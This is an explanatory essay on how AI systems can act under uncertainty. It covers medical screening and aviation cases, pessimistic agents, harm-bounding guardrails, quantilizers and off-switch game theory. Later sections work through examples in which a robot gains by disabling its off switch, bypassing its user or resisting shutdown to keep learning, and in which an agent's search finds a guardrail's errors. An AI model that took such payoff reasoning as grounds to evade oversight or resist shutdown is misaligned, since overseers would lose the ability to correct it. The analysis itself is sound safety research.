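The wording of a warning matters too. Gray recommends "31 out of 100" instead of "31%" because people find counts easier to understand than probabilities. Saying "31 out of 100 patients with similar symptoms" also makes clear what the figure refers to. But a well-worded warning is useful only if it appears when the system is likely to be wrong. Arslan and colleagues found that BODHI made GPT-4.1-mini hedge much more. They would also need to compare how often it hedged in right and wrong answers to learn whether the hedging was informative.

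### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial, which involved real patients, tested a different way of dividing work between software and people. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

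Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If that figure counts individual readings, about 12% of the scans had a second reader.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of the two methods. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

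| Measure | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether AI-supported reading was no worse than the usual method, allowing for an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The confidence interval also includes no difference. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is therefore true of the women in the trial, but the result does not establish that the method prevents interval cancers.

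The share of cancers found at screening was higher with AI, and the difference was statistically significant. Given 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, the percentages work out to about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more cancers found, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would help to distinguish the two groups.

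The results support using software to decide where a second radiologist is most useful, but not letting it clear scans by itself, because a radiologist still read every scan. The software's score measured cancer risk rather than uncertainty, so MASAI did not test passing on uncertain cases. A scan that was hard for the software to interpret could still get a middling score and go to one radiologist.

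CoDoC, which Google DeepMind and its partners published in 2023, was closer to that idea. It learned from past cases when to rely on an AI's confidence score and when to defer to a clinician. Its developers evaluated it on existing records, whereas MASAI tested staff and software working together.

England has begun a larger screening trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If the researchers track interval cancers, a trial of that size could estimate the difference much more precisely.

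### Air France 447

A radiologist can take a second look at a mammogram without putting the patient in immediate danger, but pilots may have to take over within seconds. On an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, the tubes that measure airspeed froze over, and the autopilot disengaged because its speed readings had become unreliable. That left control to two pilots who were not used to flying the aircraft at 38,000 feet. As Gray recounts from the French investigation, they made a series of errors and stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the ocean and killed everyone on board.

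It made sense for the autopilot to switch off, since its speed data was unreliable. The danger came from suddenly handing a difficult task to people who had little practice at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. A machine takes over the routine work that keeps people skilled, then leaves them the unusual cases where they need those skills most.

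Gray suggests that the crash might not have happened if the autopilot had explained the uncertainty about airspeed and given the pilots information to help them deal with it. That could have helped, but pilots would still need practice in manual flying. Radiologists could similarly lose practice if software took over all the easy scans. Those in MASAI avoided this risk because they continued to read ordinary scans as well as difficult ones.

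### False alarms on the Smiler

Needless stops had led the operators of the Smiler rollercoaster to override a genuine warning. Gray argues that they might have trusted the safety system more if it had given separate warnings for a track known to be unsafe and a track not known to be safe. Staff would respond to the first by dealing with a known obstruction, and to the second by going to look. In both cases, the ride should stay stopped until someone has checked the track. Otherwise staff could learn to ignore the "not known to be safe" warning.

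Alarm fatigue, the loss of attentiveness caused by frequent alarms, can cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive system. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hospital patients are in danger. At one setting, a monitor detects 9 of them and raises 91 false alarms. At a more cautious setting, it detects all 10 but raises 390 false alarms. If staff respond to 95% of alarms at the first setting, they reach an average of about 8.6 of the patients in danger. If the extra alarms at the cautious setting reduce their response rate to 70%, they reach an average of only 7. Staff reach more of these patients at the cautious setting only if they respond to more than about 86% of alarms.

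BODHI's questions could have the same effect. Requests for clarification appeared in 97.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's responses to difficult cases, which may have been appropriate. If they appeared almost as often in responses to easy cases, doctors would learn little from seeing one and might start to skip them. A useful test would therefore include easy cases and record how often doctors answered.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

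On the Boeing 737 MAX, the MCAS software kept acting on bad information instead of handing control to the pilots. MCAS adjusted the aircraft's control surfaces when it detected a risk of stalling, so that the plane would handle like older models. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Incorrect sensor readings activated the software after take-off on two aircraft, which crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019. Gray argues that Boeing had in effect assumed the algorithm would never make an error.

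The software had only one sensor reading and nothing to compare it against. If a second sensor had disagreed, that would have been a reason to stop acting on either reading, even without knowing which was right. A rule for passing uncertain cases to a person would not have helped by itself, because the software could not detect that this case was uncertain. It would first have needed an independent check on the sensor.

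Stopping MCAS would not have been enough, because the pilots would still have had to fly the aircraft safely, as the Air France pilots had to after their autopilot stopped. A designer who adds a check to a system like MCAS must also make sure that the crew know when the system has stopped, what has failed and how to fly without it.

### Can a machine be humble?

Some critics object that "humility" is the wrong word for this. In *Computer Says*, an editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma define epistemic humility as a disposition to acknowledge the limits of one's knowledge and share them with others. They argue that an AI system cannot have this virtue because it has no knowledge, consciousness, self-awareness or moral agency, and they warn against describing it as a virtuous partner. BODHI's website comes close to doing so when it calls medical AI an "epistemic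 agent".

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues defend their language of humility partly with examples from animals. They cite research in which rats sought more information when unsure, and argue that humility is a functional necessity for systems that face uncertainty and high stakes. The rat example shows that useful caution doesn't require anything like a moral outlook. Their other example, of bonobos helping strangers, seems to illustrate generosity more than awareness of ignorance.

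The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. Starke and colleagues accept that a system can display humility in a derivative sense, by behaving as a humble adviser would. They draw on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea that designers can build technology to encourage virtue in its users. Such software might ask doctors to justify a judgement, point out that a patient's records are incomplete, or treat a disagreement between doctor and machine as a sign of uncertainty.

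A system might also display a note that its recommendation does not take into account certain information, such as the patient's own experience of an illness, so that the doctor knows to ask about it. This does not require estimating a probability, since developers know in advance what kinds of information the system never receives.

Choi, an educator and theologian, raises a more troubling objection by distinguishing humble behaviour, which people can learn and programmers can code, from a humble character, which a system cannot have because it "has no self to humble". A chatbot can produce a careful pause or "I'm not sure" more smoothly than most people, so users may take modest wording as evidence of good judgement and trust the system more than they should.

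Safety depends less on the system's character than on whether it is more cautious when it is more likely to be wrong. A model that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer sounds humble but does not help the doctor decide which answers to check. Starke and colleagues warn that excessive caution can mislead when the evidence is strong, and that humility has clinical value only alongside competence.

Developers and hospitals can show humility in a way that software cannot. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues want developers to document whom their training data represent and how a model is likely to fail, and want hospitals to refuse systems that lack adequate validation. Their example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which IBM trained on synthetic cases and hospitals adopted with little real-world testing. The system then recommended unsafe treatments. Testing it on real patients' records before adoption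 could have exposed the problem, whereas more modest wording on the screen would not have made those treatments safe.

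## How should a system act when its model of the world may be wrong?

A lender can consider each applicant separately, but a robot or software agent takes many actions in a row, and each one affects what it can do next. It usually plans with a model that predicts the results of its actions, and the effect of a small error in the model can grow over a long plan. Suppose a warehouse robot's model predicts a 1% chance of falling each time the robot crosses a ramp. Over 20 crossings, the predicted chance of at least one fall is about 18%. If the true chance per crossing is 4%, the chance of at least one fall is about 56%.

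Stopping is riskier for a robot than for a program that reads scans. When the program stops, the scan is unchanged, but a robot that stops halfway across a ramp may block it. Trial and error, which suits job interviews, is a bad way to learn about irreversible actions.

### Planning for bad cases

Robust optimisation applies maximin to models by choosing the plan whose worst result across a set of models is best. Suppose a robot can cross a ramp or go the long way round. Each crossing saves time worth 1, a fall does damage worth 40, and tests put the chance of falling between 1% and 4%, with 2% as the best estimate. At 2%, a crossing is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so a planner that relies on the best estimate uses the ramp. A robust planner sends the robot the long way round, because at 4% a crossing is worth 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

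Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe 2005 work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui on planning for the worst case within a margin of error. Cohen and Hutter point out that the planner needs roughly accurate probabilities for every situation, and that getting them means observing the failures it is supposed to avoid. They also cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, who found that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

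Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is less extreme. The planner picks a share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%, and chooses the plan with the best average over that share. Suppose an action yields 10 with 95% probability and −50 with 5% probability. Half of the worst 10% of outcomes are −50 and half are 10, so their average is −20. As the share grows to 100%, the average rises to the ordinary expected value of 7.

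Unlike robust optimisation, this method needs a probability for each outcome. It also protects only against bad outcomes that the model includes. If the planner uses a single model in which the action always yields 10, the worst 10% of outcomes also average 10, so the result does not reflect the risk that the model is wrong.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter designed an idealised agent that considers many models and asks for help. It works as follows:

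1. The agent starts with a weighted list of possible models of the world and updates the weights by Bayesian methods after every observation.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps the top ones until their combined weight exceeds a cut-off, β.
3. It scores each plan by its expected reward under the worst of the models it kept, and picks the plan with the highest score.
4. It estimates how well a mentor would do in its place. The mentor can be a person or a known safe policy. For this estimate, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights.
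5. It defers to the mentor if the estimate beats its own plan's score by more than a random margin, or if its own score is zero, the lowest possible. Otherwise it takes the first action in its plan.

Suppose the agent has two models, with weights of 95% and 5%. A risky action yields 10 under the first model and −50 under the second. A safe action always yields 5. The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Risky action | Safe action | Choice |
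|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 7 | 5 | Risky |
| Average of the worst 10% | −20 | 5 | Safe |
| Average of the worst 75% | 6 | 5 | Risky |
| Pessimistic agent, β = 0.95 | −50 | 5 | Safe |
| Pessimistic agent, β = 0.90 | 10 | 5 | Risky |

At β = 0.90, the pessimist keeps only the first model, since that model's 95% weight already exceeds the cut-off. That makes the pessimist less cautious than an agent that maximises expected value. If the possible loss were 5,000 instead of 50, the risky action's expected value would be about −240, but the pessimist would still choose it. Designers who worry about very unlikely disasters therefore need a cut-off extremely close to 1.

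An agent that always takes the safe action never learns which model is right, because both models predict the same result for that action. Deferring to the mentor is meant to solve this problem. If the agent expects the mentor to take the risky action, and draws its random margin uniformly from a range that Cohen and Hutter suggest, it defers on about 4% of turns. Once the mentor has taken the risky action and received 10, the agent can rule out the second model. If the second model is right, however, the mentor's action causes the loss. Because the agent leaves risky experiments to the mentor, the mentor needs to know better than the agent which ones are safe.

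### What Cohen and Hutter proved

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and its chance of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can surpass the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened in the agent's history. For any such event in a broad class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. If the event does happen, it will probably be because the mentor took the action that caused it. The designers don't have to foresee or describe the event.

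Cohen and Hutter prove this by imagining a "twin" of the true model. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. Before then, no observation can favour the true model over its twin. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin on its list, so any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case score of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or defers.

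The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β) / w, where w is the twin's starting weight. If w is one in a million, keeping the failure chance below 1% requires β above 0.99999999. The agent would then have to consider almost every model it finds remotely credible. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period under the mentor's control could raise the weight of the true model, and its twin's weight would rise with it.

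The results depend on several assumptions. The agent's list must include the true model and a correct model of the mentor. The agent must also have enough computing power to work through the list, which is possible only for very simple sets of models. The performance results hold only in the limit and do not establish how long the agent needs to catch up with its mentor.

The safety result also doesn't distinguish good precedents from bad ones. If the mentor has already caused some kind of harm, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it. The same reasoning discourages the agent from causing beneficial events that have never happened before, because they have twins too.

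*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies pessimism to a common training method that rewards a system for results but penalises it for departing from a trusted demonstrator's behaviour. The developer often has only an imitation of the demonstrator. With an ordinary Bayesian imitation, the penalty roughly means "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". With a pessimistic one, it means "Don't do anything I might never do", which is much safer in unfamiliar situations. But a pessimistic imitation may rule out every option, and people may have to keep supervising the system.

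### Bounding the probability of harm

Another approach leaves the agent's planning unchanged and adds a guardrail, a program that estimates each action's chance of causing harm before the agent takes it and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for an estimate that would not fall below the true chance of harm, even though nobody knows which theory of the world is true.

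They compare the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory. A majority vote may go against that member. The highest estimate on the committee is certain to be at least as high as the right member's, but it may come from a member with an absurd theory. Bengio and colleagues therefore take into account how credible each theory is. Suppose there are three theories about a proposed action:

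| Theory | Credibility | Chance of harm | Credibility × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| B | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| C | 5% | 60% | 3% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by credibility, is about 5%. The first cautious method uses the chance of harm from the theory with the highest figure in the last column, here 60%. With enough data, the method's estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm. The proof requires independent observations from an unchanging source, and it doesn't establish how much data is enough.

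The second method also works when conditions change, as they do for an agent whose own actions affect what it observes. It ranks the theories from most to least credible and keeps each one whose credibility is at least a fraction α of the combined credibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it kept. Theory C has 5% of the total credibility, so the method drops it when α is 10% and gives a 5% chance of harm. When α is 4%, the method keeps theory C and gives a 60% chance. A guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 10% chance of harm would allow the action in the first case and block it in the second.

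If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting credibility, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the estimate never falls below the true chance of harm. This requires the true theory to have some credibility from the start.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these methods in a simple game. The agent had ten actions, whose average rewards depended on a hidden rule, and it started by treating 1,024 possible rules as equally likely. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, but it "exploded" and ended early if a reward exceeded a fixed limit. The actions with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

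When α was close to zero, the second method rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. When α was close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first method was about as restrictive as the second was with a low α.

These results are discouraging for the guarantee. Each rule started with a credibility of 1 in 1,024, so 90% assurance in this game would require an α below about 0.0001. But the method was close to useless when α was near zero. At more practical settings, it lost the formal assurance and did not clearly improve on the average. When α was high, it also usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

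Risks also accumulate over repeated actions. In the researchers' tests, even a guardrail that knew the true rule allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of an explosion. To keep the total risk below 10%, it would have to limit the risk on each turn to about 0.4%.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and several of the same researchers propose building a program that would supply such estimates, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would check another system's proposed actions. According to the paper, it must be at least as capable as that system, so that the system can't easily get around it. The 2024 bounds offer a way to make the Scientist AI's harm estimates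 deliberately high when credible theories disagree.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) gives a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a Scientist AI with hidden goals. The AI's training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it would learn to explain what people write rather than imitate it. Developers would never reward it for the effects of its answers on the world.

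The guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the logarithm of the odds by a set limit or more. With a limit of 0.5, it would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the log odds would rise by 0.69. But it would release one that raised the chance from 30% to 40%, because the log odds would rise by only 0.44, although this adds 100 times as many percentage points of risk. An institution using this rule would probably also want a limit on the total risk.

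Under the main theorem, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with a similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound's usefulness depends almost entirely on whether both numbers are small, and the paper concedes that nobody can calculate either one directly in practice.

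Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because a major harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 conversation turns each, with the guardrail wrongly approving every turn. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 1 in 10 to the power of 20,000. But a single flaw could cause many of these errors, much as one gap in a bank's data could make the bank wrong about everyone like Ben. The theorem does not assume independence, and the paper presents the figure only as an illustration.

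The argument covers hidden goals, but not mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures safety by what the data support, and does not establish whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant dangers. A Scientist AI could therefore meet every condition of the theorem and still approve a harmful action because its model of the world was wrong.

LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the approach involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This may be true of training the predictor, but a guardrail still involves a trade-off because a stricter limit blocks more harmless actions.

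In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project (LawZero, 2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other AI systems. The research LawZero listed on its website that month did not include a test of a Scientist AI system, so there is still no direct evidence of how well one would work.

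### Choosing less aggressively

A quantilizer is an agent that starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a careful person might take, and picks at random from the best of them, say the top 1% by expected value. It doesn't always take the action that looks best, since an action's estimated value may be extremely high only because the model is wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely to be safe. An agent that searched the heap for the highest-scoring apple might pick the rotten one.

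A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of actions in a trusted distribution makes any action at most 100 times as likely as under that distribution. If a careful person would take a disastrous action once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would take it at most once in 10,000. Over 100 separate decisions, the risk could reach about 1%.

The main difficulty is finding a trusted distribution, since records of human behaviour include mistakes and may not cover new situations. Designers must also choose what share of the options to keep. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses quantilizers that receive faulty reward signals, and leaves open how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether the method is worthwhile, because it makes the agent perform worse at everything,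 including tasks where its model is accurate.

### Penalising side effects

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve later. The designer gives the agent some extra goals that it does not pursue. Before acting, the agent calculates how well it could achieve each of these goals if it took the action and if it did nothing. It adds up the differences, divides by a scaling factor, multiplies by a chosen penalty strength λ and subtracts the result from the action's reward.

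Suppose a robot can take a shortcut worth 3 that breaks a door, or a slower route worth 2 that changes nothing. If it did nothing, it could score 10 on one extra goal and 8 on another. After the shortcut, it could score only 4 on the first, because that goal requires a working door. This change of 6, divided by the original total of 18, is one third. Multiplying by a penalty weight of λ = 6 gives a penalty of 2, which reduces the shortcut's value to 1. The robot therefore takes the slower route, even though nobody told it that doors matter.

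According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents in simple test environments avoided side effects and still earned reward, even when the extra goals were random. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) identify three weaknesses in the method. The agent needs to know the best possible result for every extra goal, which is hard to calculate outside simple environments. Designers have no principled way to choose λ, and the method does not guarantee any particular rate of harm.

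Overman and Bayati replace the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple checks, and adjust λ during use. If the target is one bad outcome in 20 actions, λ rises 19 times as much after a bad outcome as it falls after a good one. Over time, the rate of bad outcomes settles at or below the target if the default action is safe enough. In their tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the observed rates were close to the targets. But λ rises only after a bad outcome, so the method suits frequent, tolerable errors and offers little protection against a single catastrophe.

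### Too many models to check

The exploding bandit had only 1,024 possible rules because each depended on ten yes-or-no features. With 100 such features there would be about 10³⁰, far too many to check one by one. A realistic model of a hospital or a road would be even larger.

Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that neural networks could estimate the answers quickly, but such estimates contain errors that an agent may find. If a guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful actions and its errors are independent, an agent that keeps proposing different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting one approved within 100 attempts. This can happen without the agent intending it, because any search for actions that score well and pass the check will tend to find those whose danger the guardrail underestimates. Limiting repeated attempts would help, as would human review after several rejections.

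### If the true model is missing

The guarantees of the pessimistic agent and the harm bounds both require the true model to be among the possibilities, and in practice it may not be. The worst case on an incomplete list can be much better than what happens. For example, a flight-control program could plan for the worst of many models of wind and weather, but if the angle sensor worked in every model, the program could still make the same mistake as the software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

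When none of the models a system considers is correct, more data tends to favour the ones that predict most accurately overall, which may still be wrong about rare dangers. A driving model that predicts ordinary traffic perfectly but leaves out children running into the road can fit the data better than a rougher model that includes them.

Cohen and Hutter use a list that includes every computable model. This makes it reasonable to assume that the list contains a correct model, but makes the calculation impossible. A more practical safeguard is to monitor whether all the models keep predicting events poorly, and to hand over control when they do. That works only if the models' errors show up before they cause serious harm.

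### When caution stops the system

A longer list of models is more likely to contain the true one, but it is also more likely to contain, for any given action, a model in which that action is disastrous. If every action has a disastrous worst case, the worst cases no longer help the agent choose. Cohen and Hutter's agent then defers to its mentor, while the agent in the exploding bandit game ended the game.

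Deferring to a mentor is reasonable if the mentor is available and has time to think. It is less reasonable for an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour, because so many requests could cause alarm fatigue. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that demonstrations of harmless behaviour could help limit it. Such demonstrations would let the agent discard theories that treat ordinary actions as dangerous.

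Even a system that stops only when it should needs something safe to do next. Most of these methods treat inaction, or handing over to someone else, as the safe default. The 2026 Scientist AI argument explicitly assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and leaves cases where withholding is itself risky for separate analysis. Its guarantee limits how much harm the system adds compared with never answering, so it offers little protection to a patient who needs an answer.

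Suppose a dose from an automated insulin pump has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, while giving no dose has a 5% chance. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 0.5% would block the dose and expose the patient to the higher risk. The pump should compare the two risks, and its designers should treat "no dose" as an action with consequences. Similarly, a driverless car that stops in a fast lane because its model is uncertain may cause a crash, so it needs a fallback such as slowing down and pulling onto the hard shoulder. Designers have to choose and test the fallback for each setting, because one that is safe in a warehouse may be deadly on a motorway.

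## How should a system act when it is unsure what people want or what is right?

A system that predicts the results of its actions perfectly can still do harm if its designers gave it the wrong goal. Assuming the worst about the facts offers little protection, because the system may score outcomes by the same faulty goal under every model it considers. Researchers have therefore tried to build systems that are uncertain about their goals as well.

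### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice doesn't think of lava, so her instructions don't mention it, and a robot that follows them literally may drive into it.

Their method treats the stated goal as evidence about what Alice wants, not as a complete definition of it. The evidence covers only the terrain she had in mind. On a map without lava, a goal that penalises lava and a goal that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the robot cannot infer from her instructions which one she would prefer. The method has four steps:

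1. The robot works out how it would behave on the training map if it pursued the stated goal.
2. It considers many possible true goals and gives more weight to those under which that behaviour scores well compared with other behaviour.
3. It draws a sample of goals according to these weights.
4. On a new map, it chooses the route with the best result under the worst goal in the sample.

The robot weights each possible goal w in proportion to P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w). P(w) is the goal's weight before the robot receives Alice's instructions, and φ lists how much of each terrain the robot crosses in step 1. β represents how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is, and Z(w) corrects for goals that would give a high score to almost any behaviour.

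The caution comes from the last step, planning for the worst goal. Suppose three goals remain equally likely, and a square of lava is worth −10, 0 and +10 under them respectively. The average is 0, so a robot that maximised expected value would treat lava as harmless, and its uncertainty would make no difference. A robot that plans for the worst goal uses −10 and avoids the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the stated goal literally, even when the robots had no lava detector and saw only raw sensor readings. The task became much harder when a classifier first sorted the terrain into the three known types, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

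Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison. If the robot scores its starting position as zero under every goal, it tends to stay put whenever it is unsure. In these tests, it did better when it compared each route with the terrain it would have crossed in training, which led it towards familiar ground. That baseline worked because a familiar route was usually available, which may not be true in other settings.

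The method avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so the robot would steer clear of "a giant pot of gold", as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. The method also fails if the list of possible goals contains nothing close to the true one. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential. A robot has a reason to ask only if the answer might change what it does, and the same reasoning applies to letting a person switch it off.

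### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or press the off switch.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching the robot off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for the human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does better by letting the human switch it off, even though it isn't programmed to obey.

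Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. This equals 2, the value of acting at once, when e is 0.4. If the human errs more often than that, the robot has an incentive to disable the switch.

More generally, if p is the chance that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. When p is at least one half, the robot should wait if e is smaller than 1 − p, that is, if the human is less likely to err than the action is to be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so an off switch within the toddler's reach would be a mistake. Adults err too, as the Air France crash showed, so designers cannot assume that e is small.

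In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extended the analysis to a robot that learns from a human's choices, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. They found that when the human's choices are imperfect, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

Uncertainty is not enough if the robot knows something the human does not. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files, and only the user knows which version of the operating system is running. Only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

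| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **User has version 1** | +3 | −5 |
| **User has version 2** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2 and stop it on version 1, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs version 1 code without asking and waits only with version 2 code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the user even though the user is perfectly rational.

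The assistant could try to solve this by telling the human which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human. But partial communication can make it defer less, and so can giving the human more information. A company that adds a short explanation to each request therefore cannot assume that this gives the assistant more incentive to ask.

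### Errors in the robot's picture of human wishes

The off-switch result also depends on the robot having a sound method of learning what people want. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. The two cases are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. In 10% of robots, a single programming error has replaced a minus sign with a plus sign, so these robots calculate that the risky action is worth 2 or 54 and take it whatever the human orders.

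The faulty robot causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No game yields more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human plays. Adding a shutdown command does not help if the robot decides whether to obey, because it calculates that obeying would lose 54.

If the robot must obey the command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. The loss returns if the robot can find a route on which the command does not work. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no incentive to remove or avoid it.

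In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) looked for a way to detect a faulty model of what people want. In their simulations, a robot that ignored some of the things people cared about was less obedient than it should have been, while one that also considered irrelevant things was more obedient. Their proposed robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can account for them. If it often cannot, the robot keeps obeying. This improved results when the model left something out, and they conclude that designers should "err on the side of obedience" for now.

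Carey replies that the test misses some errors. If the robot's software treats two actions as the same one, its predictions of the human's orders will look perfect while it repeatedly carries out the wrong action. If one of those actions is shutting down, the robot will never shut down.

More fundamentally, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to a system already trying to serve a human's interests, which nobody knows how to guarantee. A separate shutdown mechanism is useful partly because it does not rely on the system having that aim.

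### Does the incentive fade as the system learns?

As a robot learns what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to wait. The table uses the same payoffs as before and assumes the human errs 10% of the time.

| Chance the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 | −0.5 |

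Overruling a mistaken human is harmless if the robot has correctly learned what the human wants, since the human would then want to be overruled, but it is dangerous if the robot has become confident about the wrong goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues that the problem starts before the robot becomes confident. A capable system could foresee that it will learn more, and resist being switched off so that it can finish learning and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted a version of this risk in their off-switch paper, because their model makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information.

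Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper. Russell replied that the robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had assigned the true goal zero probability at the start. With a broad enough list of possible goals, the robot would keep asking permission and acting cautiously. He added that if it learned a slightly wrong goal that still delivered 99.9% of the possible value, people would probably be far better off than without the robot.

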